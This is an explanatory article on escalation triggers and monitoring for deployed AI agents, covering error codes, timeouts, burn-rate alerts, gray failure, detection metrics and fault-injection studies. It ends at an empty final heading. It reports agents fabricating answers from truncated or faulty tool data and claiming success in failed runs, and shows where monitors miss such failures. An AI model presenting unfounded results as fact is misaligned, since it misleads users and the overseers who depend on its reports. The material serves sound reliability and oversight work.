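# Escalation triggers for deployed AI agents: infrastructure faults and behavioural anomalies

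## What is an escalation trigger, and how do faults differ from anomalies?

An escalation trigger is a rule that turns a monitored signal from an AI agent into a request for a person to look, decide or take over. An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses the steps towards a goal and carries them out through tools, such as a database query, a payment service or an email account. An agent can fail because something around it breaks, for example when a server crashes, a query takes too long or a login expires. It can also fail while every server works, because the model picks the wrong tool or acts on data that were wrong when they arrived. Operators watch servers with methods inherited from ordinary web services, but the methods for watching what an agent does and says are newer and much less settled.

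### From signal to response

OpenAI's *A practical guide to building agents* describes an agent's run as a loop. The model reads its instructions and the user's request, then either calls a tool or replies. If it calls a tool, the software around the model, which engineers call the harness, executes the call and returns the result, and the model chooses again. The loop ends when the model replies without calling a tool, calls a tool that the developer marked as final, encounters an error, or reaches a maximum number of turns. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (Zhou, Chai and colleagues, 2026) lists the other limits that commercial harnesses enforce, which cover recursion, cost per step, and time. Without these limits, a loop can run and run up costs indefinitely.

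The harness also records the run in a trace, or trajectory, which lists every model call, tool call and result in order, normally with timings, token counts and error codes. A trace can end with a claim of success even when the run failed. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* gives the example of a flight-booking agent whose trace ends with a message confirming the booking, while the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the database.

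A monitor computes a value from the trace or the servers, such as a count of failed calls, the seconds a query took, or a score for how far the run departs from earlier runs. The trigger is a condition on that value, for instance "more than two failed calls in a row". When the condition holds, the harness may log the event or retry the call without involving a person. It may instead pause the run until someone approves the next step, hand the task to a human colleague, or stop the run and notify whoever is on duty. Responses that involve a person also vary in urgency. Google's *Monitoring Distributed Systems*, a chapter of guidance for engineers who keep large services running, distinguishes a page, which interrupts someone at once, from a ticket, which waits in a queue.

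Zhou and colleagues describe three ways of keeping a person involved: approval before every consequential action, review after the agent has acted, and escalation triggers, which let the agent run by itself until a risk signal appears. Their examples of risk signals are sensitive data, irreversible operations and low confidence, none of which is a crash. OpenAI's guide rates each tool's risk by whether it can write data, how reversible its effects are and how much money is at stake, and the rating can pause the run. Maginative's *How to Build AI Agents*, a summary of that guide, adds repeated failure as a reason for a person to step in. The practical advice therefore already mixes signals about broken tools with signals about the agent's behaviour.

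### A fault is a cause and an anomaly is an observation

The terms "infrastructure fault" and "behavioural anomaly" describe different kinds of things, which makes it hard to sort triggers into one or the other by what went wrong. A fault is the start of a causal chain. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) defines it as the "adjudged or hypothesized cause" of an error. An error is a part of the system's state that may lead to a failure, and a failure is the event in which the service departs from correct service.

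An anomaly has no fixed place in that chain. Calling a run anomalous means that a person or program compared it with expected behaviour and found a difference. The difference may come from a fault, a poor choice by the model, or something harmless.

The same fault can therefore show up as an error code or as unusual behaviour. An overloaded database might time out on one run, and the harness records an error code. On the next run, it might return an incomplete table with a success code, and the model repeats the query five times because it can't reconcile the figures.

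*When Errors Become Narratives* (Wu, 2026) documents a real case that went further. Wu runs a personal-assistant agent that sends its owner a digest of news and notes. A malformed character broke a request, the server returned an error, and a logging mistake stored the error text where the agent expected data. The model then wrote a confident analysis of a "Hugging Face platform crisis" (Hugging Face is a company that hosts AI models), and the system delivered it as a routine digest. The cause was an encoding bug, but the reader received a fabrication, meaning an answer that states as fact something the agent never validly obtained.

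*Detecting Silent Failures in Multi-Agentic AI Trajectories* (Pathak, Kumar and colleagues, 2025) mixes faults and anomalies in its labels. It labels a trace anomalous if the agent left the expected path, if it called any tool or sub-agent more than once, or if the trace contained an error status. A timeout followed by one successful retry meets the last two conditions, even though an engineer would want the agent to retry. A detector may therefore score well against these labels partly by detecting error codes that a one-line rule could find.

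It is cleaner to sort triggers by the signal they monitor than by its cause. An infrastructure trigger monitors crashes, error codes, timeouts, latency or resource counters, and ignores the content of the work. A behavioural trigger monitors what the agent does or says, including its choice of tools, its path, its claims, and how well its actions fit the task. Some cases are borderline. A cap on the number of steps is an infrastructure trigger because it monitors a counter, although agents usually hit the cap because they are stuck in a loop. A pause before any high-risk tool is a behavioural trigger because it depends on the agent's choice of action, although it also fires when nothing is unusual.

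A fault is loud if it returns an explicit error to the agent or its monitor, and quiet if the call succeeds but returns wrong, stale or incomplete data. Google's chapter makes the same distinction for web services, between a response with an error code and a success response with the wrong content, and warns that only end-to-end tests can detect the wrong content. A silent failure is a failed run, whatever its cause, that produces no error signal a person can act on. (Avižienis and colleagues use the term differently, for a system that delivers no output at all.) A quiet fault doesn't always cause a silent failure, because the agent may notice the problem and report it, and a silent failure can occur without any infrastructure fault.

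### One refund, four ways

Suppose a company returns 10% of each business customer's yearly payments, and an agent handles the claims. It looks up the customer, queries the invoices, adds them up, calls the payment tool and sends a confirmation. One customer has 40 invoices of $100 each, so the correct refund is $400. The run can go four ways.

- **Timeout.** The invoice database does not answer within the limit and the query returns an error. If a retry works, the customer gets $400 slightly late. If the agent gives up, the customer gets nothing.
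- **Half the rows.** The query succeeds but returns only 20 invoices. The agent adds them correctly, pays $200 and confirms.
- **Wrong customer.** Every tool works and the total is right, but the model gives the payment tool the account number of another customer with a similar name.
- **Unusual route.** The agent skips the invoice query, opens the twelve monthly statements instead, adds their totals and pays $400 to the right account.

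| | Bad outcome | Good outcome |
|---|---|---|
| **An error appears** | Timeout, and the agent gives up | Timeout, and a retry succeeds |
| **No error appears** | Half the rows; wrong customer | Unusual route |

An infrastructure trigger can separate the upper row from the lower one, but it cannot tell apart the three runs in the lower row, because they all leave the same clean codes. Behavioural triggers have to do that, which is hard because the half-the-rows run follows the usual path step for step, while the harmless run does not. A one-class monitor, which is fitted only on healthy runs and flags departures from them, would quite possibly flag the monthly statements and pass the $200 refund.

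Other behavioural triggers examine more of the content. A deterministic check is fixed code that tests a run against its own tool results or a list of required steps. Comparing the account number in the payment call with the one from the customer lookup catches the wrong customer every time. Catching the missing invoices would require a second source, such as an independent invoice count, because $200 is 10% of the rows that came back. An LLM judge, a second language model that reads the trace and rates or flags it, might flag the number of invoices as low for a regular customer, provided the trace contains some hint of how many there should be.

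Anthropic reports a real case of an agent taking an unusual route. On a test problem about booking a flight, its model Opus 4.5 found a loophole in the airline's policy. It failed the test as written but, in Anthropic's view, served the user better. An airline might still have wanted an alert. For conventional services, Google advises never alerting merely because "something seems a bit weird", except in narrowly scoped security auditing. Applied literally to agents, this advice would rule out many behavioural triggers. Whether to rule them out depends on how much disruption false alarms cause.

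### Gray failure

Engineers of distributed systems, in which many machines cooperate to provide one service, met a version of this problem before language models could use tools. In 2017 Huang and colleagues named it gray failure. As Wu summarises their account, a component degrades while the failure detectors report that it is healthy. Huang and colleagues called the underlying condition differential observability, meaning that the problem affects the application that depends on the component, but the observer monitoring the component does not detect it.

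A later paper, *Capturing and Enhancing In Situ System Observability for Failure Detection* (Huang, Guo and colleagues, 2018), describes a typical incident in ZooKeeper, a widely used system that coordinates groups of servers and tolerates crashes well. A brief network problem and a software defect together nearly froze one deployment's whole cluster, and clients could not write data. The lead server kept exchanging heartbeats, the short "still alive" messages such systems use to detect crashes, so the heartbeat detectors reported nothing.

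Huang and colleagues' remedy, Panorama, collects evidence from the components that use a service, as they use it. In the ZooKeeper incident, those components were getting timeouts and exceptions all along, but they handled the errors locally and did not report them. Panorama detected all 15 gray failures the team reproduced, each in under seven seconds, while existing detectors found one of the 15 within five minutes.

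Several groups have since applied the idea to agents. *MeshHeal* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2026) defines a gray failure in a network of agents as a lasting drop in an agent's ability to solve tasks, below its normal level, while it stays reachable and returns well-formed replies. The drop must last because a healthy agent also gets some answers wrong. Possible causes include an overflowing context, stale memory, a failing tool or a change in the underlying model. Heartbeats miss these failures, so the system has neighbouring agents score each other's work.

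A workflow can also hide a failure. *Graph-Based Self-Healing Tool Routing for Cost-Efficient LLM Agents* (2026) tested a workflow in LangGraph, a framework for building agents as explicit state machines, against combinations of failures that its designer had not planned for. In 3 of 19 scenarios (16%), the workflow skipped a step and still finished, with no crash, error or warning. The test shows that this can happen, but the 16% is not an estimate of how often it happens in deployed LangGraph systems, because the paper promotes a rival design.

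The half-the-rows refund fits the pattern, because the database answers its health check within milliseconds even though the customer receives only half the money. Panorama's remedy would not help, since it depends on some component having received an error, and here none did. Wu argues that agents make failures even harder to detect. In a cloud gray failure the detector lacks a signal, whereas an agent can turn an error into fluent text that looks like a healthy result, a pattern Wu calls "fail-plausible". The follow-up, *Mechanizing the User's Eye* (2026), therefore places its detector on the finished outputs, where a deceived reader would eventually notice the problem. The wrong-customer refund is not a gray failure, because the model made a mistake and no component degraded.

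### How to measure a trigger

Huang and colleagues judge a failure detector by its completeness (it eventually suspects every component that fails) and its accuracy (it never suspects a component before that component fails). Studies of agents measure each by degree. Suppose the refund agent completes 100 runs, 10 of which are bad, and a trigger flags 17 of the 100.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
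|---|---|---|---|
| **Bad runs** | 8 | 2 | 10 |
| **Healthy runs** | 9 | 81 | 90 |

The detection rate, or recall, is the share of bad runs that the trigger flags (8 of 10, or 80%). The false-alarm rate is the share of healthy runs that it flags (9 of 90, or 10%). Precision is the share of flagged runs that are bad (8 of 17, or 47%).

Unlike the other two measures, precision depends on how common bad runs are. If the same trigger monitors 1,000 runs of which 10 are bad, it still flags 8 of the bad runs, but it now also flags 99 of the 990 healthy ones, and precision falls to about 7%. In the larger of the two datasets that Pathak and colleagues built, about 62% of the traces are anomalous, so a precision figure from it does not apply to a service in which nearly every run is healthy.

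Many monitors give each run a score rather than a yes or no. The usual measure of such a monitor's performance is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which equals the chance that a randomly chosen bad run scores above a randomly chosen healthy one. For example, 10 bad and 90 healthy runs make 900 pairs, and if the bad run scores higher in 810 of them, the AUROC is 0.9. Random scoring gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. Because the AUROC averages over all thresholds, a monitor can have a good one and still perform poorly at the low false-alarm rates that an operator could tolerate.

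None of these figures shows when the flag was raised. Chen and colleagues measure that separately, as the number of tasks between the start of an agent's decline and its removal from ordinary work. Within a single refund, a flag can stop the money from leaving only if it comes before the payment call. After that, someone has to ask for the money back.

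## What can triggers on crashes, errors and latency detect?

Infrastructure triggers catch only failures that show up as an error code, a missing reply, or an unusual duration or count, such as the refund agent's timed-out query. They are easy to set up because a few lines of code can compute them from records that most harnesses already keep, and they don't require examples of good and bad runs.

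### Recording a run

OpenTelemetry is an open-source project that standardises the records software keeps of its own operation, and its conventions for generative AI set the names and contents of those records. OpenTelemetry's *Inside the LLM Call* describes a trace as a tree of spans, each the timed record of one operation. The top span, `invoke_agent`, covers the whole run. Below it are a `chat` span for each model call and an `execute_tool` span for each tool call. If an agent takes 45 seconds to answer a simple question, the durations of the lower spans show whether the model was slow, a tool was slow, or the harness kept retrying.

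OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* requires an `error.type` field whenever an operation ends in an error, with values such as `timeout`, `500` or `server_certificate_invalid`. Other fields hold the number of tokens (the word fragments a model reads and writes) and the reason the model stopped. A stop reason of `length` merits its own trigger because it means the model reached its output limit, so the answer may break off in the middle even though the call succeeded.

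By default the record leaves out prompts, tool arguments and tool results, because these can contain sensitive data. An operator with default settings could therefore detect the refund agent's timeout but couldn't compare the two account numbers in the wrong-customer run.

The conventions are not final. Wang (2026), in *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions*, reports that the project moved them to a separate repository in June 2026 and had not made an official release from it by August 21. A trigger that depends on a specific field name may need rewriting after an upgrade.

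### What each signal exposes

The simplest signals are exceptions, which a program raises when it cannot continue, and status codes, which a server sends with each reply. On the web, 500 means the server failed internally, 503 means it is unavailable, and 429 means the caller has sent too many requests. Exceptions and status codes reveal broken tools, exhausted quotas and expired logins, and the code often indicates how to respond. Waiting helps with a 429, but somebody has to renew an expired login.

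Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a shared standard that complicates counting errors. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) explains that a server offers the tools and the model chooses when to call them. Model Context Protocol's *Errors* distinguishes two ways a call can fail. A tool error arrives as a successful reply with the flag `isError` set to true, and the model reads it and can try something else. A protocol error is an error reply that never reaches the model. A trigger that counts only error replies would miss every tool error, so it must also check the flag.

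A timeout detects servers that send no reply. But it shows only that the caller stopped waiting, and the server may still have completed the work. *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services* (Ranganathan, Zhang and Wu, 2025) describes cases at Microsoft where customers received a timeout code for long requests to AI models, although the servers behind the front end later completed them. If the refund agent's payment call timed out in this way, a retry could pay the customer twice.

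Latency triggers detect slowness before it turns into timeouts. They normally use percentiles, because an average can look normal even when some calls are very slow. The 95th percentile, for example, is the duration that 95% of calls stay under. In the service that Ranganathan and colleagues studied, the number of tokens generated rose by about 27% between April and June 2025. The median wait for the first token rose only from 0.09 to 0.10 seconds, but the 75th percentile rose from 0.21 to 0.27 seconds, which would fit servers running short of capacity.

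An agent's total running time is harder to interpret, because it grows with the number of steps and the length of the answers even when every server is working normally. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative AI metrics* therefore separates the time to the first token from the time per output token. For MCP calls, OpenTelemetry's *McpIncubatingMetrics* defines one duration measured by the sender and another measured by the receiver. If the agent waited 20 seconds and the tool server worked for one, the other 19 seconds passed between them.

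A harness that retries silently and succeeds hides the fault from the operator, much as the ZooKeeper clients did when they handled their timeouts locally. Counting retries keeps a record of these faults, and a rising count across many runs can show that a tool is deteriorating even while every task still completes.

A stuck agent often repeats exactly the same tool call. The Cloud Native Computing Foundation (CNCF), an industry body for server software, published one team's account of running agents in production, which lists identical consecutive calls as a signal to watch. Detecting them requires comparing the calls' arguments, so the check has to run inside the harness or on records that include those arguments. This is strictly a behavioural trigger, but it needs as little compute as a counter. It misses an agent that changes one word of its query each time, and it wrongly flags one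 that checks every minute whether a report is ready.

Budgets on steps, tokens or money eventually catch those reworded loops. Token use grows faster than the number of steps, because each model call normally includes the whole history again. If every step adds 1,000 tokens, a run of 10 steps reads 55,000 tokens and a run of 40 steps reads 820,000. The team in the CNCF account raises an alert when a session costs a multiple of that agent's rolling average. It writes that sudden cost spikes "almost always indicate a bug", but it gives no figures, and an unusually large legitimate task would also raise the cost. A budget also can't catch a short bad run. For example, the refund agent that received half the rows would read fewer tokens than a healthy run.

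Every trigger so far needs a record to read, and an agent whose process has died produces none. An empty dashboard can mean that nothing happened or that the system stopped reporting (OpenTelemetry, 2026). Heartbeats distinguish the two cases, because the monitor triggers when an expected heartbeat is missing. For an agent that runs once a night, the equivalent is an alert if no run has finished by morning. However, heartbeats can continue while no work gets done, as in the ZooKeeper incident. An agent can keep sending them while it waits for someone to approve its next step, so the CNCF team also tracks how long approvals take.

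### Why retry comes before escalation

One error is usually poor grounds for calling a person, because many faults go away. Iannillo, Owotogbe and colleagues (2026), in *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults*, separate three kinds of persistence:

- A transient fault is short-lived and clears without intervention, such as a dropped connection.
- An intermittent fault comes and goes in bursts, such as a server that fails whenever its memory fills up.
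- A permanent fault recurs on every call until someone corrects it, such as an expired key.

The first error rarely shows which kind it is, but retries give evidence. Suppose that transient and permanent faults are equally likely at the start, and that a transient fault clears on half of all retries. Three retries in a row then fail with probability 1 for a permanent fault and ½ × ½ × ½ = 1/8 for a transient one. By Bayes' rule,

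P(permanent, given three failed retries) = (0.5 × 1) / (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 1/8) ≈ 0.89.

The probability rises from 50% before any retry to 67% after one, 80% after two and 89% after three. A fourth retry would add only about five points, so it is reasonable to stop after three and ask for help.

The result depends heavily on the starting odds. If nine in ten first errors are transient, three failed retries make a permanent fault only about 47% likely. The calculation also treats the retries as independent, which they are not when they come close together, because a two-minute outage makes three retries within one second fail, just as a permanent fault would. Google's *Alerting on SLOs* suggests retries with exponential backoff and jitter, which make each wait longer than the last and add a random offset so that thousands of callers don't all retry at once. An intermittent fault can also seem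 to be over when a retry succeeds, then return an hour later, so the operator has to count failures across runs.

Agents need retries more than ordinary programs do because they make many calls per task. In February 2025, 2.72% of requests from one customer in Ranganathan and colleagues' study ended in a timeout code. If each call failed independently at that rate, 42% of runs with 20 model calls would have at least one timeout, and a trigger on any error would alert someone for each of those runs. After engineers changed how the service kept long connections alive, the customer's timeout rate fell to 0.47% in March, which would reduce the share of runs with a timeout to 9%. These rates may not be typical of agents, because the study does not report what the customer used the models for.

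### Alerting on an error budget

Retries deal with individual failed calls. Operators use an error budget to decide whether a tool or service as a whole is performing badly enough to interrupt someone. The operator sets a service level objective (SLO), for example that 99.9% of calls succeed over 30 days. The remaining 0.1% is the error budget, the share of failures the operator accepts in advance.

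The obvious rule is to alert whenever the recent error rate exceeds 0.1%. Google shows how badly this works. With a window of 10 minutes, the rule could fire 144 times a day while the service still met its objective. The better measure is the burn rate:

burn rate = observed error rate / allowed error rate.

At a burn rate of 1, the budget runs out exactly at the end of the 30 days. At a burn rate of 14.4, the service uses its budget 14.4 times as fast. Thirty days contain 720 hours, so one hour at that rate uses 14.4 / 720 = 2% of the budget. For example, a tool that receives a million calls in 30 days, with a budget of 1,000 failures, receives about 1,389 calls an hour. At a burn rate of 14.4, 1.44% of those calls fail, which is about 20 failures, or 2% of the budget.

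Google's suggested starting points combine a fast rule for severe trouble with slower ones for trouble that builds up:

| Budget used | Within | Burn rate | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1 hour | 14.4 | Page someone |
| 5% | 6 hours | 6 | Page someone |
| 10% | 3 days | 1 | Open a ticket |

Each rule also checks a second window one-twelfth as long. For example, the one-hour rule fires only if the burn rate also exceeds 14.4 over the last five minutes, so the alert stops soon after the errors do.

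These rules suit a busy tool server better than a single agent with little traffic. In Google's example, a system receives 10 requests an hour, so one failure makes the hourly error rate 10%. That is a burn rate of 100 against a 99.9% objective. The failure uses 13.9% of the monthly budget and pages someone immediately. (The chapter gives the burn rate as 1,000, but 10% divided by 0.1% is 100, which matches the 13.9%.) Google's remedies include generating artificial test traffic and grouping several related services under one alert.

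A lenient objective can instead make an alert impossible to trigger. If an operator accepts that an agent fails 10% of its tasks, a burn rate of 14.4 would require an error rate of 144%, so the one-hour rule would not fire even in a total outage. Burn-rate alerts also depend on what the operator counts as an error. If only error codes count, the $200 refund is a success and uses none of the error budget.

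### Which faults MCP developers report

How much these triggers can catch depends on what share of tool failures produce an error. The largest collection of evidence on MCP tools in these studies comes from Iannillo and colleagues, who gathered 1,774 public repositories of MCP servers in September 2025. They took up to 200 recent bug reports and proposed code changes from each repository, combined every report with its discussion into a thread, and kept 57,240 threads after filtering.

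GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, then labelled each thread by type of failure and by persistence. Two researchers independently labelled a sample of 117 threads, and a third settled disagreements. The paper reports high agreement (Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance, was 0.93 for type and 0.80 for persistence). Most threads (42,411) described no failure. Iannillo and colleagues removed these and the unclear cases. The remaining 13,824 threads make up the profile of faults that they later injected into running agents.

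| What the caller receives | Threads | Share |
|---|---|---|
| An explicit error | 9,841 | 71.2% |
| Plausible but incorrect output | 1,889 | 13.7% |
| No reply | 1,134 | 8.2% |
| Output of the wrong type or format | 559 | 4.0% |
| A late reply | 209 | 1.5% |
| Output with a minor mistake | 192 | 1.4% |

Explicit errors make up 71.2% of the profile, and the two timing faults, late and missing replies, add 9.7%. Error codes and timeouts could therefore expose about four-fifths of these reported faults. The remaining 19.1% is wrong content returned without an error, but a simple format check would find some of it.

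These are shares of reported faults, and they may differ a good deal from the shares a running agent encounters. Iannillo and colleagues warn that issue reports over-represent persistent, reproducible failures. In their profile, 91.3% of the faults are permanent, 8.0% intermittent and only 0.75% transient, as one would expect if hardly anyone reports a timeout that went away. Wrong content is probably under-represented too, because a developer has to notice it before reporting it. The threads also don't include a count of successful calls, so they can't be used to calculate an error rate.

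### Production incidents

Records from companies that run AI services are closer to operating conditions. However, the two best studies, both from Microsoft, cover only the service that runs the models, not the agents or their tools. Ranganathan and colleagues examined all 156 severe incidents in one such service between April and June 2025. About 60% began in the inference engine, the software that runs a model to answer requests. Of those, roughly 40% were timeouts and 29% were caused by running out of resources such as memory. Of all the incidents, 20% came from infrastructure problems such as bad machines, 16% from faulty configuration and 4% from operational mistakes such as badly set alerts.

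In 75 of the 156 incidents (48%), engineers took no action beyond monitoring, a category the study reserves for problems that were transient or cleared by themselves. *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) similarly found that 19.7% of the severe incidents it analysed recovered without a fix. Both figures are far above transient faults' 0.75% share of the MCP corpus. Engineers therefore spent time on many incidents that did not need them.

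Automatic monitors still raised 115 of the 156 incidents (74%) before any customer complained. In the wider sample that Chen, Yan and colleagues drew from June 2020 to February 2024, monitors raised 61.7% of the generative-AI incidents and people reported 38.3%. In Microsoft's other cloud services, people reported only 13.7%. About 11% of the monitors' alerts on generative AI were false, compared with 4% elsewhere. Part of the explanation is that nearly half of the AI services were still in development or preview and many of their monitors were adapted from older ones. The rise from 61.7% to 74% doesn't prove that monitoring improved, because the later study covers only severe incidents in one service. Both percentages also overstate the detection rate, because neither study includes incidents that nobody noticed.

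The same data show that infrastructure alerts are useful in practice because they often include the cause of the fault. One of Microsoft's monitors raised a high-severity incident when more than 4% of a service's calls failed within 60 minutes, which is a burn rate of 40 against a 99.9% objective. The alert listed 82 failures and linked to a guide for fixing the problem. Most of the failures carried only a generic message about a failed dependency, but six gave the cause, which was that an application's keys had expired. Engineers resolved monitor-raised incidents faster than those that people reported. Monitor-raised incidents also needed reassignment to another team somewhat less often (9.3%, compared with 14.3% of human reports).

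The two studies differ most on failures that return no error. All 156 incidents in Ranganathan and colleagues' data carried an HTTP error code, whereas Chen, Yan and colleagues classed 14.5% of their severe incidents as invalid inference, in which the service responded normally but the result was bad. Some were failures of the filters that block harmful text, but most were poor-quality answers. Faulty graphics processors, the chips that run the models, sometimes caused such answers by producing gibberish instead of an error. Users often found and reported these incidents.

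## What happens when a tool fails without an error message?

When a tool returns wrong data with a success code, no infrastructure trigger fires, and the agent is the first part of the system that could react to the content. If agents reliably flagged such data, an operator could build a trigger based on what they write. In 2026, several teams used fault injection to test whether agents flag wrong data. They placed software between an agent and its tools, let most calls through, and replaced chosen replies with faulty ones. They knew which replies they had changed, so they could count how often the agent reacted.

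### How often agents notice

*Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (Kraishan, 2026) used 24 multi-step tasks from the Berkeley Function-Calling Leaderboard, a benchmark whose file systems, travel bookings and trading accounts are small working programs. Each faulted run contained one injected fault, after which every tool worked normally again. Three kinds of fault were loud: a timeout, a tool that disappeared, and a call that failed because a parameter was renamed. In the quiet kind, the call succeeded but returned a result with a number shifted by 20 to 60%, an item dropped from a list or a field replaced.

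Six models ran 1,920 trials, and Kraishan analysed the 1,694 that were fault-free by design or in which the planned fault occurred. A separate model was given the affected call, its result and what the agent wrote next, but was not told whether there was a fault. It classified whether the agent had treated the result as a problem. Its classifications matched Kraishan's hand-coding in 86% of 92 cases.

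Agents treated the result as a problem in 91.3% of trials with an explicit error, 58.8% of trials with a plausible but wrong value, and 26.8% of fault-free trials. The rates for the three types of explicit error were within half a percentage point of one another, although each type requires a different response. Agents therefore seem to react much more to the error message than to whether the data make sense.

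An operator could escalate whenever the agent's own text flags a problem with a result. Taken at face value, Kraishan's figures imply that this trigger would catch 59% of quiet faults and falsely flag 27% of good results. If 50 of every 1,000 results were quietly wrong, the trigger would flag about 29 of them along with 255 good ones, for a precision of roughly 10%.

Even strong models finish fewer tasks when a tool returns a plausible wrong value than when it returns an explicit failure. In *RITE*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested ten models, including Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K3, on nine e-commerce workflows that a company already ran. They replayed recorded runs up to 167 chosen points and, at each point, gave every model the same history in three versions: with the correct value, with a plausible wrong one, and with an explicit failure. Models finished the task in 72 to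 83% of runs with the correct value, 51 to 56% with the explicit failure, and 28 to 40% with the wrong value.

One of their cases shows how a model can become more confident in a wrong value as the run goes on. A user had read an article about stocks, and the injector changed the article's category from finance to pets. The model GLM-5.2 then looked through summaries of the user's videos and found nothing about finance. It took this as confirmation that the user liked pets, although the videos contained no pets either, and it recommended cat litter.

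*AgentCheck* (Mazumder and Lia, 2026) compared more kinds of bad data, using 120 scenarios, ten for each of twelve fault types. It tested five agent configurations based on Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek V4 Pro, Llama 3.3 70B and GPT-4.1 mini, and used fixed rules to decide whether each agent handled the fault acceptably. In one scenario, a user asked for India's current population and the tool returned the 2011 census figure of 1.21 billion, with the year in a separate field. Three configurations reported that figure as current, and the other two found a more recent one of about 1.43 billion. Agents did worst when a tool returned an empty result without an error, which they often took to mean "there are none".

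In *When Tools Fail*, Zhu, Ma and colleagues (2026) deliberately made their corrupted data easy to spot, with errors such as negative prices or a count of ten items beside an empty list. The gap between faults that produced an error message and faults that didn't still remained.

| Study | What the agent had to do | Explicit error | Bad data, no error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kraishan | Treat the result as a problem | 91% | 59% |
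| Zhang and colleagues | Flag the problem and act on it | 47–59% | 21–34% |
| Zhu and colleagues | Recover from a one-off fault, after a warning that tools may fail | 81% | 28% |
| Mazumder and Lia | Pass fixed rules for handling the fault | 92% | 48% |

The levels can't be compared across rows because the tasks, faults and definitions differ, but the difference has the same sign in all four. Mazumder and Lia wrote their data-quality scenarios themselves and advise treating their finding as a hypothesis, though its agreement with the other three makes it more credible.

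Some of the misses may be unavoidable. *SSCBench* (2026) points out that later tool calls may reveal the truth in one run but not in another with the same fault. An agent can notice a contradiction only if its trace contains one, and the trace of the half-the-rows refund contained none. Zhang and colleagues left outdated values out of their benchmark because their agents would have had no way to tell how old the values were.

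### Silent ingestion

Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026), in *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, studied the final answers agents give users when tools fail. They built 30 tasks on a real file system, real databases, a local web server and a restricted command line, and injected nine types of fault. Four agents, based on Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.1 70B, DeepSeek-V4 and Claude Haiku 4.5, completed 2,100 faulted runs. A judge model compared each final answer with the known truth and classified it as correct, fabricated, or an honest failure, in which the agent reports that the data are unavailable or gives no result.

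Without the monitor that the team also built, 45.6% of faulted runs ended correctly, 37.1% in honest failure and 17.3% in fabrication. The type of fault made a large difference:

| Fault | Correct | Fabricated | Honest failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truncated data | 39.5% | 38.3% | 22.2% |
| Malformed output | 55.6% | 16.4% | 28.1% |
| Timeout | 60.0% | 14.7% | 25.3% |
| Login required | 33.3% | 13.2% | 53.4% |
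| Permission denied | 6.6% | 15.3% | 78.1% |
| Database locked | 55.3% | 6.1% | 38.6% |

The truncation runs closely resemble the half-the-rows refund. In one of them, a read returned half the rows of a sales table, and the agent reported total revenue across all rows as $32,000 when the true figure was $48,750. Kaynar and colleagues count this as fabrication because the agent presented a partial sum as the total, even though it may have added correctly. The 38.3% probably understates the danger of truncated data, because in 84 of the 307 runs where truncation was applied, it changed nothing, for example when the query returned only one row.

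The model also affects the outcome. Llama 3.1 8B fabricated in 25.9% of faulted runs and DeepSeek-V4 in 5.5%. Claude Haiku 4.5 recovered almost as often as DeepSeek-V4 (62.9% against 67.6%) but fabricated in 19.0% of runs, more than three times as often. Kaynar and colleagues argue that the fault type affects the outcome more than the model does. Fault type does explain more of the variance in fabrication, but the shares are only 6.1% for fault type and 3.8% for the model, so most of the variation has other sources, presumably the tasks and chance.

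Kaynar and colleagues call the mechanism silent ingestion: the agent accepts faulty data without retrying or flagging a problem, and builds its answer on it. When a tool returned truncated or malformed data, the agent repeated the call at most once in 554 of 609 runs (91%), and 27.8% of those 554 runs ended in fabrication. The traces do not fit the alternative explanation that agents fabricate after failing repeatedly, when they are running out of steps.

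Comparing fault types could still mislead, because different faults affect different tools and tasks. The team therefore ran a further experiment on 27 tasks, varying only the content of the tool's reply while keeping the faulty call, the tool and the persistence of the fault the same. Agents fabricated in 35.2% of runs when the reply contained misleading partial data, 19.8% when it was valid but empty, and 16.0% when it was a message that the data were unavailable.

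This is good evidence that plausible content causes much of the fabrication, though the size of the effect depends on the model. DeepSeek-V4's fabrication rate was 25% with partial data and zero with a denial. Llama 3.1 8B, the smallest model, made up answers almost as often with a denial (33%) as with partial data (37%).

### What retry counters select

These results change what an operator should expect from a retry counter. Kaynar and colleagues grouped the runs with persistent faults by how often the agent retried the same visibly failing call:

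| Retries | Runs | Fabricated | Honest failure | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–1 | 1,322 | 20.7% | 34.3% | 45.1% |
| 2 | 84 | 11.9% | 69.0% | 19.0% |
| 3 or more | 129 | 7.0% | 82.2% | 10.9% |

If the operator escalates after three retries, the trigger flags 129 of these 1,535 runs. About 106 of the 129 ended in an honest failure without any alert, so the user would have learned of the failure anyway. About 9 ended in fabrication, which is roughly 3% of the 293 or so fabrications across all the runs.

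The retry count mainly indicates which kind of fault the agent met, so these results don't show that retrying makes agents honest. Because truncated data never fail visibly, every run with that fault falls into the top row by construction and raises that row's fabrication rate. Among permission and login failures alone, fabrication stays between 11 and 15% whatever the number of retries. Reversing the rule to escalate runs with no retries would also escalate nearly every healthy run.

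A retry counter is still useful for faults such as an expired login, but it does very little to protect the customer from a confident wrong answer.

Other infrastructure counters do little better on Kraishan's quiet faults. Agents made three or more identical calls in a row in 0.8% of those runs. They hit the 15-tool-call limit in 25.9% of them, compared with 23.2% of fault-free runs, and took about half a step more than usual on average. An alert on any of these counts would hardly distinguish a run with corrupted data from a healthy one.

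Automatic retries also miss faults that produce no error message. Mazumder and Lia added retries to their weakest agent, Llama 3.3 70B, and re-ran the same faults. The agent went from passing 3 of 10 timeout scenarios to passing all 10, but with outdated data it went from 4 to 3. It also went from 3 to 10 on permission denials, but that gain is too large to expect in practice. The injector altered only one reply, so a retry succeeded, whereas a real denial is usually permanent. As harnesses get better at handling faults that return errors, silent faults should make up a larger share of the remaining bad answers.

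### Why completed runs look healthy

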